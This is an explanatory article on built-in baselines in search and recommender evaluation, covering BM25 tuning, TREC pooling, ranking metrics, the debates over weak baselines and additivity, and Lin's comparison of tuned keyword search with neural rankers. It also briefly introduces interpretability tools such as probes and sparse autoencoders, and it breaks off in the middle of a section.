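# Built-in baselines in information retrieval and recommender evaluation, and what they teach AI safety benchmarks

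## Baselines, shared tests and the methods compared

A baseline is a method that a new method should beat. Suppose a research group builds a search engine and finds that it places a relevant document first for 60% of queries. That figure alone means little, because the queries may be easy and a program from the 1990s might reach 65% on them. So the group runs an older or simpler method on the same queries and reports both scores. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, have run such experiments for more than half a century. Researchers also run them on recommender systems, which choose films, products or articles for a particular person.

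Both fields later found that many of these comparisons had been too easy to win. Search researchers reported in 2009 that a decade of published gains had not accumulated. From 2018 onward, researchers in both fields reran recent neural methods and found that many did not beat properly tuned simpler methods. One response was to build the baseline into the test so that nobody could leave it out. In search, that baseline is usually BM25, a keyword-ranking formula from the 1990s, which retrieval benchmarks still include in 2026. Since 2025, some benchmarks for AI safety research have also included simple baselines.

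A weak baseline is either a poor method for the task or a method run with badly chosen settings. Bad settings are harder to spot because the method's name in the results table stays the same. Most methods have a few numbers that the researcher must choose, and tuning means trying different values for them. The tuning budget is the number of settings a researcher tries for a method before reporting its best result. If a group tries 500 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, the gap between the scores partly reflects the extra tuning. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes a related habit in recommender research, where researchers compare a new neural method only with other neural methods and a weak baseline passes from paper to paper.

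### Who supplies the baseline

There are four common arrangements, and they differ in who picks the baseline and in how much of it an outsider can rerun.

1. The authors of a paper choose it. They pick the method, the software and the settings, and describe them as fully or as briefly as they like. Lin, Crane and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reproducible Baselines*, complained that authors often name BM25 as the baseline and add nothing further, although the name can refer to many different formulas.
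2. The makers of a benchmark publish a baseline score. BRIGHT, a benchmark of long search queries that take some reasoning to answer, came with a BM25 score, so anyone who enters a new system can set it beside that number. A bare score can still puzzle people: Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, at first got different figures, and traced the gap to an under-documented variant of BM25.
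3. The makers, or other researchers, supply code that runs the baseline. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did this for BRIGHT through Anserini and Pyserini, two free research toolkits. Anserini builds on Lucene, the open-source library inside a great many commercial search products.
4. The conference or journal requires it. Lin, in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, proposed in 2018 that conference chairs simply outlaw weak baselines, by stating in the call for papers that plain keyword models do not count as competitive and by asking reviewers about the quality of the comparisons. That was a proposal, and it's a stronger demand than the rules some journals already had. Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, mention *Bioinformatics* and the *ACM Journal of Experimental Algorithmics*, which required authors to submit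 code. A rule about code leaves the choice of comparison to the authors.

A built-in baseline is one whose score or runnable code comes with the benchmark, so that readers see every entry beside it.

### Test collections and TREC

Two search systems can be compared only if they search the same documents for the same things. A test collection makes this possible by providing a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what somebody wants to find), and relevance judgements that record which documents answer which topic. A system's output on the whole collection, typically a ranked list of documents for each topic, is called a run.

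The early collections were often smaller than a megabyte, so people could check every document against every query. That ended in 1992 with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsors with the Department of Defense (NIST, *About TREC*). The first TREC collections held between 500,000 and a million documents. Each year, the organisers hand out documents and practice queries in the spring, release the real queries two or three weeks before the deadline, and collect the runs before anyone judges the results. According to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, nobody wins TREC, and participants may not use their scores in advertising. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part in ten tasks, which ranged from product search to questions about short videos. NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) lists seven tasks for 2026, including a new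 one in which language models supply relevance labels and organisers check them against human judgements.

Nobody can read a million documents for each of fifty topics, so TREC uses pooling. NIST merges the top results from many of the submitted runs into one pool per topic, and its assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge only the documents in that pool. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant when the runs are scored.

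That last assumption is false, and *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes a test of how much harm it does, which Justin Zobel ran in 1998. Zobel took each run that had contributed to the pool, deleted from the judgements the relevant documents that only this run had found, and scored it again. This put the run in the position of a system tested after the pool was built. On the 1996 collection, a run's own unique finds had raised its score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most; on the 1994 collection the average was 2.2%. So for those collections pooling was good enough to compare systems fairly. It works less well when the pool is shallow relative to the collection, as the organisers found in 2005. A new kind of system may well also retrieve good documents that no earlier system found and no assessor has read, and each of these counts as a mistake.

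Assessors also disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, but the ranking of systems stays fairly stable when different people do the judging.

Robust04, from TREC's 2004 Robust Track, is one of the most widely used of these collections. It contains newswire text, 250 topics and unusually complete relevance judgements.

### Scoring a ranking

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. Neither measures how the retrieved documents are ordered, and searchers care mostly about that order.

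Average precision (AP) does take account of it. Go down the ranked list, stop at each relevant document, and note the precision of the list up to that point. Then add up those values and divide by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{relevant ranks}} P@r$$

Here $R$ is the number of relevant documents and $P@r$ is the precision of the top $r$ results. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6, so AP is (1 + 0.667 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.722. If the system never finds the third document, that document contributes zero and AP drops to 0.556. AP weights the top of the list so heavily that swapping the first two results, which moves the first relevant document to rank 2, lowers AP by the same amount, to (0.5 + 0.667 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.556.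 Researchers average AP over all topics and call the result mean average precision, or often just AP.

AP treats relevance as yes or no. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) allows grades. Each document has a gain $g$, for instance 0 for useless, 1 for related and 2 for exactly right, and the formula discounts that gain by the rank at which the document appears:

$$nDCG@k = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} g(r)/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{k} g^{*}(r)/\log_2(r+1)}$$

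The denominator is the same sum for the best possible ordering, $g^{*}$, so a perfect ranking scores 1. For the ranking above, with a gain of 1 for each relevant document, the numerator is 1 + 0.5 + 0.356 = 1.856 and the denominator is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so nDCG@10 is 0.871. The same ranking scored 0.722 on AP, so scores from the two measures can't be compared directly. Papers often multiply nDCG by 100.

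Hit rate is a cruder measure, used mostly in recommender research. For each user, the researcher hides one item the user chose and asks the system for a list of $k$ recommendations. Hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item appears on their list, so HR@10 = 0.6 means that the hidden item was in the top 10 for 60% of users. Hit rate ignores the item's position on the list, so papers tend to report nDCG as well. With a single hidden item at rank $r$, nDCG is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 at rank 1 and 0.5 at rank 3.

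Zobel and colleagues warn that reporting several such measures adds little independent evidence, because the measures correlate strongly. They also calculated that even a hundred queries are almost certainly too few to detect a small but real improvement, and many TREC collections have only fifty.

### BM25 and RM3

BM25 comes from Okapi, a search system that Stephen Robertson and colleagues entered in the third TREC in 1994. It ignores word order and grammar. For each word in the query, it computes a number from how rare the word is, how often it occurs in the document and how long the document is, and then it adds the numbers up. In the form that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give for a search without any feedback from the user, the score of a document $D$ for a query $Q$ is

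$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\;\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\;\cdot\;\frac{f_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|D|}{L}\right)+f_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_t$ the number that contain word $t$, $f_t$ the number of times $t$ occurs in $D$, $|D|$ the length of $D$, and $L$ the average document length.

The logarithm measures rarity. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in 10 of them has a weight of 4.55 and a word that occurs in 200 has a weight of 1.38. (A word in more than half the documents would have a negative weight. Lucene's version adds 1 inside the logarithm to prevent that.)

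The fraction on the right accounts for repetition. It approaches 1 as $f_t$ grows but never reaches it, so a word's contribution stays below its rarity weight however often the word appears. The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly extra mentions lose their effect. For a document of average length, the fraction rises from 0.83 after one mention to 0.91 after two when $k_1 = 0.2$, and from 0.09 to 0.17 when $k_1 = 10$.

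Document length is trickier to handle. Wordy writing inflates the word counts, so they should be divided by length, but not when a document is long because it covers more material. The setting $b$ allows a compromise by controlling how far the formula corrects for length, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1.

The theory behind BM25 gives no guidance on how to set $b$ or $k_1$. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and of $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 work reasonably well in many circumstances, though the best values vary with the documents and the queries. Anserini's defaults are $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, both below those ranges.

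A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the query is "river otter" and the collection has 1,000 documents averaging 100 words each. "Otter" occurs in 10 of them and "river" in 200. Document A is a 50-word note that mentions each word once. Document B is a 300-word article that mentions "otter" twice and "river" eight times.

With Anserini's defaults, the length factor for A is 1 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and multiplying by $k_1$ gives 0.72. Each word then contributes 1 / (0.72 + 1) = 0.581 of its rarity weight, so A scores 0.581 × (4.547 + 1.384) = 3.45. For B, the length factor is 1.8, and multiplying by $k_1$ gives 1.62. "Otter" contributes 2 / 3.62 = 0.552 of its weight and "river" contributes 8 / 9.62 = 0.832, so B scores 3.66 and ranks first. The eight mentions of "river" in B count for only about 2.2 times as much as one mention would have.

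Now change $b$ to 0.75, well inside the usual range, and leave everything else alone:

| Document | Words | "otter" | "river" | Score at b = 0.4 | Score at b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 1 | 3.45 | 3.80 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 8 | 3.66 | 3.22 |

The order reverses. Both settings are reasonable, and both runs would be labeled "BM25" in a paper. Which setting is better depends on what people searching this collection want.

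Small differences in the formula itself seem to matter much less. Some versions multiply the fraction by $k_1 + 1$, which scales every score equally and changes no ranking. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, ran eight variants on three newswire collections with the same text processing and found no significant differences. On Robust04, AP ranged from 0.2516 to 0.2571. But their queries were ordinary, and the treatment of repeated query words can start to matter when queries are several paragraphs long. Robertson's original formula had a separate component for these words, which later versions dropped as unimportant, counting the word again each time it occurs.

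BM25 is also part of many systems that compete with it. In a common design, BM25 retrieves some candidate documents with little computation, and a neural network then reorders them. A dense retriever skips the BM25 step and uses a neural network to turn the text of queries and documents into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It then ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's.

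RM3 improves on a keyword search by running it twice. After searching with the original query, it assumes the top documents are relevant, picks out their most characteristic words, and mixes these into the query for a second search. For "river otter" the new words might be "holt", "fish" and "mammal", and the second search can then find a page about holts that never uses the word "river". RM3 has three settings of its own: how many documents to use, how many words to take from them, and how much weight to give the original query. Lin tried up to 50 documents, up to 50 words and eleven weights, for a total of 27,500 combinations. Robertson and Zaragoza call the general approach blind feedback and note that it helps on average but tends to fail on difficult queries, because the top documents from the first search may be poor.

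### Recommending items

Recommender research mostly works on the top-n task. The data are a large table of users and items, marking what each user has bought, watched or rated. For each user, the system must produce a ranked list of $n$ items that the user has not yet chosen and will probably like. There is usually no query.

A nearest-neighbour recommender solves this by similarity. In the item-based version, each item $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{r}_i$ with one entry per user, and two items are similar if the same people chose both. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues use this formula:

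$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_j\rVert+h}$$

Without $h$ this is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when exactly the same users chose both items and 0 when no user chose both. The shrink term $h$ lowers the similarity most when few users chose the items. If the same two people watched two obscure films and nobody else did, the films' cosine is 2/2 = 1. Two popular films with 200 viewers each, 150 of them shared, get only 150/200 = 0.75. With $h = 10$, the obscure pair falls to 2/12 = 0.17 and the popular pair to 150/210 = 0.71. To score a candidate item for a user, the recommender adds up the candidate's similarities to the items the user already has, counting only the $k$ closest neighbours. The user-based version finds users with similar histories and recommends what they chose. Either version can also weight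 the entries in the table with BM25, which treats users and items roughly as if they were words and documents.

The popularity baseline is even simpler. It recommends the most popular items to every user and has nothing to tune.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

In AI safety, the methods compared are often ways of reading or changing what happens inside a language model. As the model processes text, each layer computes a vector of activations, $\mathbf{x}$, for every word or word fragment.

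A probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations to detect a concept. The researcher collects sentences labelled French or not French, records $\mathbf{x}$ for each, and fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $c$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+c$ is positive for French and negative otherwise. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. The researcher can also shuffle the labels and train the probe again. This is a random control, which repeats an analysis on randomised material to show what results the method produces when there is nothing to detect.

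Steering means changing a model's output by prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or editing its activations. The simplest activation edit replaces an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction associated with the concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It computes feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$ from the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and rebuilds them as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{c}$, where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is one dictionary direction and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping nearly all of the $f_i$ at zero. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature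 stands for, usually by reading the passages on which it is strongest. They can then use $f_i$ to detect the concept and $\mathbf{d}_i$ to steer the model with it.

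## 1998 to 2009: retrieval gains that did not accumulate

Speech recognition researchers have long charted their error rates year by year, including their moves to harder recordings once errors on a set fell to a few percent. Zobel and colleagues point out that search research had nothing similar. Individual papers reported better ranking methods, but no chart showed what the improvements added up to. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) provided such a chart. A longer paper by the same group that year, *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, became the standard reference for the result.

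### The survey

The group went through every paper from 1998 to 2008 at SIGIR, the main annual conference on search, and every paper from 2004 to 2008 at CIKM, another large conference. They kept the papers that reported scores on TREC collections for ad hoc retrieval, the ordinary case of running a new query against a fixed set of documents. That left 108 papers, 90 of them about improving the rankings. Four of the 108 shared an author with the survey. For each paper, they plotted the baseline's score and the improved system's score as a connected pair above the year of publication.

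If gains accumulate, both baseline and improved scores should rise over time, because this year's improved system becomes next year's baseline. They did not rise on TREC-7, a collection from 1998. The vast majority of scores fluctuated within the upper half of the range that the original TREC participants had reached, and even in 2008 some new results fell below the participants' median. Across all the ad hoc collections, only three papers reported a score above that of the best original automatic run. Luck may have helped that run, since it was the best of many, but later researchers could tune their systems against relevance judgements that the original participants did not have.

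The most awkward comparison was with Terrier, a search system available for download since 2005. It scored an AP of 0.248 on TREC-7 using BM25 with $b = 0.3$ and query expansion with ten words from the top three documents. Only four of the results published since Terrier's release were higher.

Readers would have had trouble noticing this from the papers alone. Researchers had divided the survey's 11 base collections into subsets or merged them, so the 108 papers used 83 different collections.

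The one exception was the topic distillation task of TREC 2003, in which a system has to find the main pages of good websites on a broad subject. Published scores on this task rose over the following years. There may have been more left to gain because the web offers evidence that newswire lacks, such as links between pages. The rise shows that the method could detect progress where there was some.

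### Objections to the flat line

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) found in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the charts often compared results from different kinds of query. A TREC topic has a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative, and researchers can use any of these as the query. The best official runs commonly used all three, while many later papers used only the title. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew a set of the charts for titles alone, later papers had beaten the best official title-only score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results had beaten it. Comparisons between title-only results and the Terrier figure need the same caution, because Terrier used both title and description.

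So "no improvement in a decade" is too strong for short queries, though the redrawn charts still contained plenty of weak baselines. Using a different method, Zobel and colleagues also found little or no evidence of improvement between 1994 and 2008. Raw scores from different TREC years aren't comparable, because each year has new topics and some topics are harder than others. They therefore standardised the scores, which means rescaling them using the results of reference systems.

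Perhaps there was nothing left to gain. In *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), Trotman and Keeler found that BM25 put at least one relevant document in the top ten results for more than 84% of queries on the TREC collections and more than 96% on collections of Wikipedia articles. They also took topics that two people had judged independently and scored the second person's relevant documents, as if they were a search result, against the first person's judgements. BM25 often scored about as well. If people agree with each other no better than BM25 agrees with them, a better formula can do little to raise the measured score.

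The plateau would then be a ceiling, but the evidence for that is thin. Three of the collections had two sets of judgements for only 4, 5 and 15 topics, and one relevant document in ten is a lenient standard. Kharazmi and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which Cummins and colleagues searched for the ideal query for each topic and found queries that nearly doubled a baseline system's AP. So much better rankings were possible, even if nobody knew how to find those queries without using the relevance judgements.

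### How a significant gain can be no progress

Most of the gains may well have been real, and the survey doesn't imply that the papers reported false results. A significance test compares two systems on the same topics and estimates how likely such a difference would be if the change had no effect. It doesn't measure whether the first system was any good.

Suppose a research group's system scores 0.20 on TREC-7. Adding a new idea raises the score to 0.22 and improves 40 of the 50 topics. The gain easily passes a significance test, but the score is still well below the 0.248 that Terrier reaches out of the box. The next year, another group adds a different idea to its own 0.20 system and also reaches 0.22. After ten such papers, the literature contains ten significant improvements of 10%, but the best score is still 0.22. If each paper had improved on the one before by 10%, the score would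 be about 0.52.

Armstrong and colleagues saw something close to this. A paper's final score depended more on its baseline's score than on its publication year.

The natural defence of a weak baseline is that the idea would have helped a strong system too, but the researchers didn't have one. This is sometimes reasonable, because some of the best systems are commercial or depend on private data. The defence depends on additivity, which means that a gain over a weak baseline persists when somebody adds the same idea to a strong one.

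### Two ideas with the same effect

Gains fail to add up when two ideas fix the same problem. Suppose a collection has 50 topics. For 40 of them, the relevant documents use the same words as the query, and a plain keyword search gets an average precision (AP) of 0.25. For the other ten, the documents use different words (for example, "myocardial infarction" where the query has "heart attack"), and the AP is 0.05. The mean AP over all 50 topics is 0.21.

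One group adds a medical thesaurus, which supplies the missing words for eight of the ten difficult topics and raises each topic's score to 0.25. Another group finds missing words with blind feedback, the technique behind RM3, and also fixes eight topics, seven of them the same.

| System | Difficult topics fixed | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain keyword search | 0 of 10 | 0.210 |
| With thesaurus | 8 of 10 | 0.242 |
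| With feedback | 8 of 10 | 0.242 |
| With both | 9 of 10 | 0.246 |

Each group compares its system with the plain search and finds a gain of 0.032. A paired t-test, the usual significance test for such data, gives a p-value of about 0.004, so both results are publishable. But adding feedback to a system that already has the thesaurus gains only one more topic, and the improvement shrinks to 0.004, with a p-value of 0.32. Both papers were right about their own experiments, but adding their gains together would predict a score of 0.274 for the combined system, which is far too high.

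### Tests of additivity

The 2009 group tested this on Indri, an open-source search engine, by switching standard techniques on and off in different combinations. As Kharazmi and colleagues recount, the techniques included stemming (treating "otters" and "otter" as one word), query expansion, and ranking documents higher when query words occur close together. The gains were additive on average, but each technique's benefit depended on which others were on. The group concluded that researchers should test a new idea on a range of configurations.

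Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether newer techniques behaved the same way, and mostly studied diversification. A query such as "jaguar" could mean the car or the animal, and a diversification method reorders the results so that the top of the list covers both. They took 71 runs submitted to the TREC Web Track between 2009 and 2011, none of which used diversification, and applied nine variants of diversification to the top 100 documents of each run. They scored the results with a version of nDCG that gives less credit for repeating a subtopic. They divided the range of the runs' original scores into three equal parts, which made 19 runs weak, 42 medium and 10 strong.

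A method called xQuAD significantly improved 94.7% of the weak runs, 59.5% of the medium runs and 10% of the strong runs (one of ten). It was given TREC's official list of subtopics for each query, an advantage that a real search engine doesn't have. Another method, which used no subtopics, significantly improved 42.1% of the weak runs and made 20% of the strong runs significantly worse.

Both the strong and the weak runs could still have been improved, so the result can't be explained by the strong runs already being too diverse to improve. Kharazmi and colleagues checked this by using the relevance judgements to put each run's top 100 documents in the best possible order. These ideal lists scored 24% higher on average than the diversified ones.

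The same pattern appeared in data from other researchers, who had used sentence structure to reorder the results in 30 runs from a tweet search task. Nearly all the weaker runs improved, none of the stronger ones improved significantly, and two of the three versions of the method significantly harmed some very strong runs. Testing an idea on many weak baselines helped only a little in predicting its effect on a strong system. If the idea significantly improved at least three quarters of the baselines, one could be fairly confident that it wouldn't harm a strong system, but not that it would help.

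Then Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, repeated the experiment on the same 71 runs and came to a different conclusion. Their argument turns on one setting. xQuAD builds its list one document at a time, and scores each candidate as

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{relevance to the query}+\lambda\cdot\text{coverage of new subtopics}$$

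Kharazmi and colleagues had used $\lambda = 0.9$, the value that worked best across runs, for every run. This gave relevance a weight of only 0.1. That is probably fine for a weak run, whose relevance scores are poor, but a strong run needs its scores to rank the good documents at the top. Akcay and colleagues also learned from Kharazmi's group that it had computed relevance with BM25 instead of the runs' own scores, so a strong system contributed only its 100 documents.

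Akcay and colleagues went back to each run's own scores and chose $\lambda$ separately for each run, using different queries for tuning and testing. The table shows how many runs xQuAD significantly improved. The first column of figures gives the 2016 results, and the other two give the 2017 results.

| Runs | λ = 0.9, BM25 relevance | λ = 0.9, run's own relevance | λ chosen per run, run's own relevance |
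|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| Medium | 25 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| Strong | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A second method, CombSum, improved six strong runs, up from three. Both changes were needed. With BM25 relevance, xQuAD improved only three of the ten strong runs, even after tuning. Akcay and colleagues concluded that these methods can achieve additivity, but that careful tuning matters more when the baseline is strong.

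This is a good correction, though ten strong runs is a small sample. On a second measure, which classed eight runs as strong, tuning raised the count only from one to three. The methods also still had the official subtopics. Together, the two studies support the fairly modest conclusion that a gain over a weak baseline is a poor guide to how the same idea, with the same settings, will affect a strong one. The idea may still help after retuning, but that has to be tested.

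Researchers have since had nearly the same argument about language models. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) tested MUGI, a method that has a language model write five imaginary documents answering the query and then adds their text to it. On a set of web search queries from TREC 2019, this raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.695. They then gave the same expanded queries to SPLADE++, a neural system that already adds related words to queries and documents. As with the thesaurus, the gain disappeared, and here the score also fell, from 0.731 to 0.686. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (2023), by researchers at Johns Hopkins, the Allen Institute for AI and Yale, had already found across 24 retrieval systems and 12 datasets that expansion helped the weaker systems and generally harmed the stronger ones.

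But Bigdeli and colleagues deliberately did no tuning for each system. *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* (Barron, Trotter and colleagues, 2026) tested SPLADE-v3, a later version of the same system, on three scientific collections, varying how much weight the original query kept when combined with generated text. All 90 settings that gave the original query at least 30% of the weight beat plain SPLADE-v3, with best gains between 4.8% and 9.5%. Every failure came when the original query had only 10% or 20% of the weight. The two studies used different collections and SPLADE versions, so they aren't directly comparable, but their disagreement looks a lot like the dispute over $\lambda$.

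### EvaluatIR

Armstrong and colleagues also built the record that the field had lacked, a public website called EvaluatIR that stored runs for many text collections. Researchers could upload a new run, have the site score it, and compare it statistically with older runs on the same collection. Reviewers could check whether a claimed improvement was a real advance. The site kept the ranked lists as well as their scores, so people could also apply new measures to old systems. This matters because the usual measure had shifted from precision to AP and then to nDCG.

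Hardly anyone used the site. In 2011 Zobel and colleagues, three of whom had helped to create it, admitted that uptake appeared to be slow. In 2018 Lin wrote that it "never gained traction" and that several similar efforts had also floundered. But researchers had heard the diagnosis. By October 2018 the longer of the 2009 papers had more than 130 citations and about 700 downloads, and people had organised workshops on the issues it raised.

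The main reason seems to be that using EvaluatIR could make a researcher's work harder to publish, while citing the paper carried no such risk. Armstrong and colleagues anticipated this. They called use of the site "a challenging step", because few new methods could compete with established systems and reviewers might reject the papers outright. Lin describes it as a collective action problem. A group that compares its method with the best known system while others keep using weak baselines publishes less for the same work. No conference required authors to use EvaluatIR, so each group had a reason to wait for the others.

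Diversification research fits that account. Kharazmi and colleagues examined seven SIGIR papers from 2010 to 2012 that introduced or improved diversification methods. By their thresholds, 44.4% of the baselines were weak, 55.6% medium and none strong. They suggested repeating the 2009 survey, which Yang, Lu and colleagues later did for Robust04 in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019).

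Lin also points to a technical gap in EvaluatIR, which stored runs but not the code that produced them. Stored runs are enough for some purposes, such as testing reordering methods, which Kharazmi and colleagues did on 71 of them. But a researcher with a new way of indexing documents or rewriting queries needs a working copy of the strong system to try it on. The 83 collection variants can't have helped either, since results on a home-made subset can't be compared with a database of standard runs.

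Shared records may still be useful. Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues note in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform (Extended Abstract)* that leaderboards for particular search tasks have become quite popular. There is also some evidence that leaderboards help in graph learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with networks such as molecules or citation links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the baseline scores in published papers with the best scores previously published for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly worse than one another paper had already reported. The rate was lower on OGB, a benchmark with a maintained leaderboard. But it was also lower on LRGB, a fairly new benchmark where better scores had had less time to appear, so the leaderboard may not fully explain the lower rate on OGB.

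Later projects have taken up both parts of the idea. Bassani's *Towards a Repository for Information Retrieval Runs* describes a new site for sharing ranked lists. Fröbe and colleagues collect the software, and their platform runs each submitted system on test data that its developers can't see. They ran 50 standard systems on 32 tasks in less than a week. The results also let them check how often the better of two systems on one collection was also better on another. When they ranked pairs of systems on a 2019 web search task, the order held for 88.1% of pairs on the 2020 edition, 73.9% on TREC-7, and only 31.0% on the TREC Web Track of 2013.

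## 2018 to 2019: tuned keyword search against neural rankers

In the decade after the 2009 survey, search researchers took up neural networks, which had already brought large gains in speech recognition, image recognition and language processing. Work on neural rankers grew rapidly from around 2016. *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reported "exciting progress", including networks that beat the best earlier machine-learned rankers, which relied on hand-made features. But it also acknowledged that search had seen no breakthrough like those in speech or vision, and that nobody had yet identified what neural rankers could do that older methods couldn't.

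Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, was blunter in a December 2018 opinion piece, writing that it was unclear to him whether neural rankers were better than the old methods. He limited the question to ad hoc retrieval without behavioural data (the query and click logs that search companies collect and academics can rarely get).

### Two recent papers

Lin picked two neural ranking papers from the previous two months, both published in leading conferences or journals. He called them Paper 1 and Paper 2 because he wanted to document a common problem without attacking anyone. Both reported results on the newswire collection Robust04.

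He then tuned keyword search on the same collection. For BM25, he tried all 760 combinations of 40 values of $k_1$ and 19 values of $b$, and for RM3 he searched the much larger grid described earlier. To keep this fair, he used cross-validation, choosing the settings on some groups of topics and scoring the method on the others. He used the same groups as each paper.

| AP on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
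|---|---|---|
| The paper's plain keyword baseline | 0.2499 | 0.238 |
| The paper's best non-neural baseline | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| The paper's best neural model | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 | 0.2526 | 0.2528 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

For Paper 1, the neural model and tuned RM3 are effectively tied. Lin tuned RM3 either after fixing the BM25 settings or together with them, and the table shows the better result for each paper. The other method gave 0.2954 for Paper 1, slightly below the neural model. The neural model also had higher precision in the top 20 results, 0.3948 compared with 0.3871. Lin couldn't test any of these differences for significance because he didn't have the paper's ranked lists. Still, Paper 1 had reported a significant improvement over competitive baselines, and most of that improvement disappeared.

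The paper's baselines weren't careless, either. Its plain baseline used query likelihood, another keyword formula, and Lin got almost the same score when he tuned it himself (0.2496). The paper also included RM3, but ran it on top of query likelihood, while Lin ran it on BM25 and tuned the combination. Lin's version scored about 0.011 higher, which is as much as the paper's neural model had gained.

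Paper 2 lost clearly. Its authors called their baselines very strong, but Lin's plain BM25 beat both of them, and RM3 was missing altogether. (In fairness, they had included Robust04 mostly for context, and their main experiments used another collection.)

### Why the baselines were weak

Lin gave two reasons why his baselines scored higher than other people's. The first is that papers describe their baselines vaguely, which he and others had already criticised in 2016. Besides choosing a formula, whoever builds a baseline has to decide how to split text into words, whether "otters" counts as "otter", which common words to drop and how to handle odd cases. There are dozens of such decisions, and they often appear only in the code. Lin cites an experiment in which four systems all implemented BM25 but differed substantially in ranking quality. Kamphuis and colleagues later found that eight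 versions of the formula performed about equally, which is compatible with that experiment because they held the text processing fixed.

The second reason, which Lin thought mattered more, was that researchers put too little effort into tuning baselines, since careful tuning only shrinks the win they can report. He suspected confirmation bias rather than cheating, because people have little reason to keep working on a number that already looks right to them.

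The figures support this for Paper 1, but for Paper 2 the choice of method mattered more than the tuning. Lin's BM25 scored 0.015 higher than the paper's BM25, and adding RM3 raised the score by another 0.046. Even RM3 with Anserini's default settings, which scored 0.2903 in a later experiment by Lin's group, would have comfortably beaten Paper 2's best model.

### The survey of 109 papers

Two papers might not be representative, and Lin said he wasn't generalising about the whole literature. So Yang and colleagues, including Lin, went through eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 and added a few papers found by other searches. They found 130 papers with results on Robust04, of which 109 reported usable AP scores. For each paper, they recorded the best baseline and the best new result, and compared them with three fixed reference points: the median title-only run from the original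 TREC evaluation in 2004 (0.258), the best run from that evaluation (0.333), and untuned RM3 from Anserini.

| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the TREC median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the TREC median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six papers beat the best run of 2004. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper that merged the rankings of several systems. Scores showed no obvious upward trend over the years.

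Some of the 109 papers were about speed or theory and never aimed for a high score, so the 60% overstates the problem somewhat. Of the 91 non-neural papers, 58% had best results below untuned RM3. Lin had chosen neural papers because he thought a fashionable field was more prone to exaggerated results, but weak baselines were nearly as common in the other papers.

### Five neural models on a strong baseline

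Yang and colleagues also tested whether the gains from neural models were additive. They took the ranked lists from tuned BM25 with RM3, had a neural model score the same documents, and blended the two scores:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{neural score}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{RM3 score}$$

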